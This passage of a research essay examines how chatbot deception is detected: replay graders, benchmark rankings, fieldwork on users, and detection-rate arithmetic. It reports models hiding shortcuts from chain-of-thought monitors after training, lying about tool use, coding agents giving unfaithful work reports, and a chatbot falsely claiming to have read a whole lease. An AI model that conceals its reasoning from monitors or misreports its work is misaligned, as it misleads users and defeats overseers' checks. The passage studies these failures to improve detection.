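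The "37 times" figure needs careful reading because Sheahan and Carroll also give an average error of 3.6 times for the eight misalignment categories, six of which are agentic. A perfect forecast has an error of 1, so the agentic errors can't be 37 times larger on the same scale. The comparison may use the gap between the two rates in percentage points, which tends to be wider for common failures. It is safe to say that WildChat is clearly worse at predicting these failures, but how much worse is uncertain.

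Companies usually hide their models' reasoning traces, which puts outsiders at a further disadvantage. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the traces from the grader but still showed it the tool calls, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. The ferry example would lead us to expect this, because the doubt about last year's timetable appeared in the trace but not in the reply.

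Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four laboratories. They had the models answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, which uses invented scenarios and simulated users. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

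A method that starts from a seed about sabotage and one that starts from someone saying hello ranked the models in almost the same order. If this agreement holds up, it is some evidence against the view that invented tests and real conversations measure different things.

Sheahan and Carroll are rightly cautious about the agreement between the two methods. Both may only be measuring how well made a model is. A model that hallucinates less and follows instructions better would do well on both, regardless of how it would behave in a dangerous situation. Both sets of scores also follow a similar trend over time, so some of the agreement may come from newer models being better in general. Sheahan and Carroll also had to identify some of the models in the Petri results from release dates.

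The judge was also an OpenAI model, and some of the models it graded were OpenAI's. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. A ranking by overall misbehaviour also doesn't show which model is most likely to lie about a tool. Two models could share a rank even if one invents search results and the other gives in too easily to improper requests.

### Graders that depend on candid reasoning

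Several of OpenAI's graders check for mismatches between a model's written reasoning and what it told the user. If a model's reasoning no longer includes its doubts, those graders can't find them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that reasoning traces generally seem to reveal intent today but may not in future.

Google has already seen something like this happen in training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from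 11.2% to 36.4%. Google published the report in October, the same month as a shorter post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, 1,000 at the start became 1,260 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459. A monitor that searched the reasoning for telltale words would have shown a large improvement. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

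These shortcuts occurred in training tasks, and Google didn't release the model, so they don't show that any chatbot is hiding its lies from graders. Training doesn't always have this effect, either. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier research as inconsistent on whether training by reward makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. But the experiment shows how OpenAI's rate of fabricated facts could fall without any benefit to users. A model that learned not to write "I'm not sure this paper exists" in its reasoning could go on citing the paper, and the grader would no longer count the citation as fabricated.

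One remedy is to compare replies with evidence that the model doesn't write. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, has a separate auditor check the agent's final report against the record of what the agent did. The auditor classes an agent as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the outcome, without trying to decide whether it meant to. An agent that fails at a task and admits the failure isn't classed as deceptive. Doubtful cases go into a separate category and don't count as honest.

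*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, also leaves intent aside. It treats a transcript as evidence of what the chatbot said but not of what was true, so the auditor has to name the documents, tool results or other facts to judge the chatbot against. A chatbot fails if it contradicts them or claims more certainty than they support. The second test could catch the ferry reply even without a reasoning trace. If the chatbot found only last year's timetable, the tool result would show that, and stating "21:40" without a caveat would express too much certainty.

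Checks like these work best where a log or document exists, so they are much better suited to false claims about tools than to praise for a short story.

### What the records leave out

OpenAI's study used conversations only from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, the developer interface, Codex (apart from the test with staff) and every conversation with a file attached. It therefore misses conversations in which a solicitor uploads a contract or a student uploads an essay, and people may well use temporary chats for embarrassing questions. The rates in the table apply only to the conversations that remained, and could be higher or lower elsewhere.

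The replays also stop after one reply. The opening may be a long conversation, but the user in it was responding to the old model. If the new model is a little warmer and the user would respond by confiding more, the replay won't capture that. Williams and colleagues report that simulating further turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments. That seems plausible for false claims about a tool, since the lie and the evidence against it are usually in the same turn.

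Replay is less convincing for failures that build up between the user and the chatbot. Another of OpenAI's categories, emotional reliance, covers replies that encourage harmful dependency. The rate was 12.6 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2. The replay predicted 10.6 for GPT-5.4, but the graders found 32.1. Replaying a single reply might miss such a change because reliance develops over many turns with the new model. The study doesn't show that this was the reason, and differences in the replay software could have caused the gap instead.

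The graders also look for replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, as the Replika companion did for Chail. They found 5.2 such replies per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, or about one in 19,000. This is a rough measure of how often such replies occur in real conversations, but not of how many people receive them, because one person in a crisis can account for many turns. It also doesn't measure whether any of those people came to hold their beliefs more firmly.

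To learn how a chatbot's answer affected a user, someone would need to know what happened outside the chat. A user who reads "there are no internships in Boston" may ask a careers adviser, who gives them a list of internships. Another may take a job in a shop instead. If both close the window without replying, their transcripts will be identical. A company with records of later conversations might find the first user asking for help with an application to the aquarium, but it would have to be looking for that, and many people never mention how things turned out.

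The case of the woman who misread her screening test is even harder to detect. Her mistake doesn't appear in the original transcript, and a replay wouldn't reveal it either, because there is no user to misunderstand the new answer.

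## What field observers can detect and what they cannot replace

A researcher sitting with the woman when she read about her screening test could have asked how likely she thought she was to be ill. Several research teams have watched people use language models, or have read their conversations closely. Most wanted to learn how the models change people's work, so they mention deceptive failures mainly in passing.

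### Fieldwork on people who use language models

For *Configuration Work*, Alcaras and Ricci (2025) followed eight final-year master's students in Paris for seven months while the students worked as interns, consultants or research assistants. They collected 30 hours of group meetings, 8 hours of interviews, 400 pages of the students' notes and more than 600 chatbot conversations that the students donated. People often hide or play down their chatbot use at work, so Alcaras and Ricci met the group in a studio, where the students could speak openly, instead of observing them in their offices.

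The students ran into enough invented answers to become wary, and they found the constant checking exhausting. A legal intern noticed that ChatGPT could sound like a lawyer, and an economics student thought it could pass for a typical economist, which made errors harder to catch. Some students preferred using it outside their own field, partly because they could judge the results by cruder standards. Such standards work fairly well for code, since students can see whether it runs, but they are bad for catching false statements.

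So the study revealed deceptive failures only through the experiences that students described. Alcaras and Ricci deliberately started from what users see as problems, not from known faults such as invented answers. A study designed this way can explain why checking answers wears people down, but it can't count the false answers that the students believed.

In *Feeding the Brain and Selling the Soul*, St. Gray, Kochever and Zarei (2026) observed their own use of models. They research future cars for a company, and for nine months they tried out models as pretend customers, creative partners and junior researchers. They spent at least a hundred hours on this and kept their prompts, the replies and daily notes. In one test, a pretend customer said that a digital avatar in the car might be worth considering if it could reduce stress with traffic updates or alternative routes. When they had a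 model summarise the responses, it turned this doubtful remark into an endorsement, presenting the avatar as a companion that comforts drivers and makes them less stressed.

An analysis tool made a similar mistake with real people. Its output listed the small capacity of a memory card as a worry among participants, but the remark came from the researcher running the session. St. Gray and colleagues could catch both errors because they had the original words. They couldn't check some of the tool's other findings, which sounded plausible but came without usable references to the data.

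Programmers are easier to observe because much of their work happens on one screen. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers use coding agents, models that can edit files and run commands. They observed for 45 minutes in each session and surveyed another 99 developers. Nine of those observed were working in their own field and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three were doing unfamiliar work and watched what the program did without necessarily reading the code. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) mentions a similar study by Kumar and colleagues, who observed 19 developers working on 33 issues.

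Huang and colleagues asked what developers value, how they control agents, which tasks suit agents and how developers feel about using them. They didn't set out to check whether the agents' reports about their own work were true.

Records of such work suggest that this would have been worth checking. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports in which agents told developers what they had done. In 162 of them (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done", so the proposed change that the user wanted to update stayed as it was.

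That percentage isn't comparable with the rates for single ChatGPT replies. Each report contained about six claims that the researchers could settle, and the count includes claims that may have been true but lacked support.

Two other related studies were unlikely to catch a chatbot deceiving its users. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes 70.8 hours spent over 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise teaching staff. The researcher observed the builders and their expert advisers, not the staff who would use it. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users went without their chatbots for four days and kept a diary. The diaries show how much the participants had come to depend on chatbots, but there were no chatbot answers to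 check during those four days.

### Complaints and false apologies

Conversation analysis is a method from sociology in which a researcher goes through a conversation turn by turn to see how each speaker treats what the other has just said. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) applies it to 24 conversations from WildChat, six of them in detail. In one, from April 2023, a user asked GPT-3.5 for the page with their laptop's drivers and got three dead links in a row. After the user complained, the chatbot apologised and wrote that the link "may have changed since I last checked", though it had never checked a link. This is the same kind of failure as the false claim about Python, but the chatbot made it while apologising for another mistake.

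In another conversation, a user told the chatbot to play a character who makes up answers. After receiving a string of dead download links, the user asked whether they were fake websites that the chatbot had made. "You got me there!" it replied, and apologised for misleading the user. Erdal argues that the model was only mirroring the question, rather than confessing intent. It gave this suspicious user an admission of guilt, whereas it had given the disappointed laptop owner a technical excuse. The chatbot's answer would therefore be poor evidence if a field researcher asked it why it had said something.

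A third user wanted the lines in which Pausanias, an ancient Greek travel writer, mentions laurels for Olympic athletes. The chatbot quoted some lines and linked to the passage. The link happened to work, so the user read the page and found that the lines weren't there. The user then asked for the full text of the passage, got a longer version of the invented lines, and left without replying. An observer in the room would have known why, but someone reading the transcript might take the silence for satisfaction unless they compared the quotation with the page.

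Erdal found these conversations by searching for users' complaints and for repeated apologies, so the collection contains only failures that users noticed. Yang and colleagues likewise built their categories of false claims from cases that each began with a user's challenge, although their 37% comes from a separate random sample.

*A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model* (Okada, 2024) looked at what non-experts seemed to believe when they talked to a chatbot. They often misunderstood the system, such as by expecting it to share knowledge it didn't have. These beliefs affect which false statements a person will accept.

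Some errors are hard to challenge because they look like part of the record. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes cases in which a model presents an altered version of the earlier conversation as settled. For example, a user might set a budget of £2,000, and twenty messages later the chatbot might write "within the £3,000 you mentioned". People normally correct misunderstandings they notice, but in these cases they may see no sign of an error. An observer who relies on memory could easily miss it too.

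### How many replies an observer has to see

Suppose a failure occurs in a share *p* of a chatbot's replies. The chance that a single reply is free of it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* replies in a row are free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An observer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs this to fall to 0.05, which gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, this is roughly 3 ÷ *p*. The table uses two of the rates that OpenAI's graders found in GPT-5.4's real conversations, along with three made-up cases. It assumes the observer watches someone who gets 60 replies in a working day, which is a guess for a heavy user.

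| Failure | Rate | Replies needed | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault that is common in one kind of work | 1 in 10 | 29 | Half a day |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 per 100,000 | About 1,450 | 24 |
| Lying about tools, if the observer recognises one lie in five | 41.4 per 100,000 | About 7,200 | 120 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 per 100,000 | About 8,500 | 142 |
| A very rare failure | 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | 500,000 |

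Half a million working days is about 2,000 years. Searching records helps with rare failures, since a hundred million replies should contain about ten cases, but somebody still has to recognise them. OpenAI's replays can't detect failures rarer than about one message in 200,000. A tester who suspects what triggers a rare failure can set up that situation a thousand times in an afternoon. This is probably the only practical way to look for the rarest failures.

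The one-in-five recognition rate is an assumption, but an observer without the tool log would easily miss a lie like the one in the loan example. Even with the coding agents' records, GPT-6 Astra caught only about 60% of the unfaithful claims when Yang and colleagues asked it to find them. A person looking only at the screen would probably do worse.

Collecting transcripts gives most researchers a much better chance of spotting a lie than sitting beside people for a few weeks. If the 600 conversations that the Paris students donated had five replies each, about six of the 3,000 replies would contain a lie about a tool at GPT-5.4's rate. A reader who recognised one in five of these lies would have a 71% chance of spotting at least one.

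Coding agents make unfaithful claims often enough for field observers to encounter them. At the rate Yang and colleagues found, seven work reports give a 95% chance that at least one contains an unfaithful claim. If the same rate applied in the 13 sessions that Huang and colleagues watched, and each session produced a report, the sessions almost certainly included some unfaithful reports, but the researchers would have had difficulty identifying them.

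### When failures cluster

The formula assumes that every reply has the same chance of failing and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Real failures often cluster. Suppose one user in 48 has a broken tool that makes the chatbot lie in 10% of its replies, and nobody else is affected. The average is about 208 lies per 100,000 replies, almost the same as GPT-5.4's rate for lying about tools, but 1,450 replies no longer guarantee a 95% chance:

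| How the observer spends 1,450 replies | Chance of seeing at least one lie |
|---|---|
| 1 user, 1,450 replies | 2% |
| 29 users, 50 replies each | 46% |
| 145 users, 10 replies each | 86% |
| 1,450 users, 1 reply each | 95% |

Ethnographers usually spend a long time with a few people. This is the worst way to look for a clustered failure if they choose those people at random, but the best way if they have a reason to choose users whose tool is broken. An observer sitting with such a user needs only 29 replies to detect the failure.

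Observers therefore do best where a failure is common in one kind of work, and they also do well where it shows in what people believe or do next. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, an agent added some code to a database program and said that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's routine had been discarding every command because each began with a comment. An observer would have seen the restart and the user's reaction.

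Such trouble is hard to miss once it starts. In these cases, dealing with the disputed claim took the user a median of three further messages and the agent nearly six minutes of recorded work. But if the user hadn't restarted the server, the observer would have seen nothing wrong and would probably have thought the task was finished.

### What gets in an observer's way

Privacy is probably the hardest obstacle to remove. One of the Paris students said she could ask ChatGPT questions that she might feel stupid asking someone else, because it wouldn't judge her. Another had it write short scripts for her phone calls and felt a bit odd telling people about them. A researcher sitting beside them would be another person who might judge them. Chail seems even less likely to have let a researcher watch him talk to his Replika companion. Donated transcripts don't require an observer in the room,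 but people choose which conversations to donate.

Being watched can also change how carefully people check. Huang and colleagues asked developers to think aloud as they worked, and *LEXARA* (Palani and Setlur, 2026) had 16 data analysts rate each of a chatbot's replies and correct the bad ones. People who have to rate every reply will probably read more closely than usual, so the researcher sees them catch more errors and believe fewer. A chatbot user can also save an embarrassing question until the researcher has left, whereas Hutchins's sailors had to bring their ship into port whoever was watching.

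The observer also has to know the subject. Hutchins could learn navigation and then follow most of what happened on the bridge, but a chatbot user may ask about a lease, a rash and a spreadsheet in one morning. Eleven of the 13 developers in the observation study, and 65 of the 99 in its survey, said their own expertise was critical to using agents well. Checking is hard even for professionals. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of developers rated reviewing code they hadn't written as very or extremely demanding, and 57% said the same of uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete.

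A researcher can bring in experts to read the transcripts afterwards. But the experts who advised the team building the teaching chatbot got tired of repetitive tasks and struggled to design criteria for judging a technology they didn't know well.

Watching people also takes a lot of time. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 recorded sessions. Observing that many sessions, at 45 minutes each, would take more than 15,000 hours, before any transcription or analysis.

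Models can also change during fieldwork. OpenAI's replay study covered four models over a period about as long as the Paris fieldwork, and the rate of lying about tools tripled between the last two. A researcher who spent those months in one office would have had trouble saying which model the findings were about. Findings about people probably last longer. An adviser who assumes that a chatbot has looked up any exact figure it gives won't immediately stop assuming so when a new model arrives.

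An unreleased model has no ordinary users to observe. Johnson, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Innovation*, partly addressed this by having nine families spend four weeks using "Nova", a family wellness assistant whose replies researchers wrote behind the scenes. In about twenty minutes, one family went from looking for a new home to planning a holiday to potty training. That is useful to know before anyone builds the product, because a chatbot could easily confuse the topics. But because people wrote the replies, the study can't show what false claims a real model would make. A company's own staff can try out an unreleased model, though they know more about its weaknesses than most customers will.

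### Positions on replacing, supplementing and ordering the methods

The Brown Data Science Institute's call for evaluation led by affected communities is still the closest thing to a published argument for replacing benchmarks. Even strong supporters of ethnography ask for less. Johnson and colleagues call it indispensable for understanding AI in real social settings, but they want it to supplement rapid product development. They criticize companies that experiment on customers or use simulated people in place of real ones.

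St. Gray and colleagues likewise oppose using models as stand-ins for research participants, and they have some evidence. Real people who tested the digital avatar raised many of the same themes as the simulated customers, but the share who preferred each version was very different. This fits the medical trial, in which simulated patients did better than real participants. Both results are evidence against relying on simulated users, but not against tests with an answer key.

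Test builders can also see their tests as a supplement to studying users. Palani and Setlur made a toolkit for evaluating chatbots that analyse data and draw charts. They say that evaluating the model's part of the work requires methods that "complement rather than replace" traditional user studies.

Researchers disagree more about which method should come first. *ai evaluation with humans* starts with cheap tests of the model alone, which saves money because nobody has to recruit participants for a system that would have failed anyway. Hollan and colleagues preferred to start with fieldwork and draw the questions for experiments from it. The US standards agency NIST includes three levels in its ARIA programme: tests of the model, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) and field testing with users.

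The tests that take the least effort should come first when researchers already know what they are looking for. Otherwise, those tests can only measure the wrong thing precisely. Palani and Setlur started by using a browser extension to record the 16 analysts as they each used a commercial chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes, then turned those conversations into test cases. Six developers then tried the toolkit for two weeks. Unlike most existing tests in this area, its test cases include conversations in which a later question depends on an earlier answer. The toolkit measures the quality of charts and explanations. It doesn't test specifically for deception, but the same approach could work for that too.

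The study of coding agents gives some evidence that reading real cases improves automated checks. Yang and colleagues used their categories of false claims to build a detector. It caught 87% of unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The plain request to GPT-6 Astra caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The detector also had more detailed instructions for comparing claims with the records, so the categories may not explain all of the improvement.

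Defenders of controlled tests, such as Smith and colleagues, argue that a single act of apparent deception has too many possible explanations. An observer can't ask a worried tenant to repeat the same conversation with one word changed. Fieldwork can suggest a cause, but confirming it usually takes an experiment.

### From one observed episode to a check after release

In an invented example, a researcher spends two weeks at a housing charity where advisers use a chatbot to read leases. A tenant asks whether she may sublet a room. Her adviser uploads the 40-page lease, and the chatbot replies that it has read the whole document and found no restriction on subletting. The adviser tells her to go ahead. When the researcher asks why he didn't check the lease himself, he says that the chatbot reads every page and he doesn't. That evening, a volunteer solicitor finds a ban on subletting on page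 31.

The researcher now has a false answer and the adviser's reason for believing it, but she doesn't know what caused the error. With permission from the charity and the tenant, she obtains the tool log, which shows that the document reader returned only the first 25 pages and gave no warning. She suspects that when the reader silently cuts a document short, the chatbot sometimes claims to have read all of it, but one lease can't show whether this happens often.

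The company then searches a week of records from users who have allowed it. Suppose it finds 200,000 questions about uploaded documents, and in 6,000 of them the file reader returned only part of the file. Reviewers read a random 400 of those 6,000 conversations and find the false claim in 60, or 15%. That suggests about 900 cases a week, give or take 200. OpenAI's replay study wouldn't have found them, because it left out every conversation with a file attached.

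These numbers also show why the charity was a good place to look. Someone watching randomly chosen document questions would need to watch about 660 for a 95% chance of seeing the false claim. At the charity, 19 would be enough if nearly all its leases are long enough for the reader to cut short.

The company then runs a controlled test, asking the same question twice about each of 200 long leases. The document reader cuts the lease short both times but adds a notice listing the missing pages only the second time. Suppose the chatbot falsely claims to have read everything in 31 cases without the notice and in 3 with it. Only the notice changed, so its absence must account for most of the false claims. The company could also show 200 people an honest reply, which says that the chatbot saw only the first 25 pages, and ask them whether the tenant may sublet. If many still say yes, the wording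 needs more work.

The company adds the notice to the product and searches its records again. If the reviewers read another 400 conversations with shortened documents and find no false claims, the true rate is probably below 0.75%, by the earlier formula run backwards. That could still mean up to 45 cases a week, so the company may want to read more than 400.

The researcher also goes back to the charity. The advisers may now see that 15 pages are missing and open the lease at page 26. Or they may have seen the message so often that they skip it, in which case tenants would still get bad advice even though the chatbot's replies were accurate.
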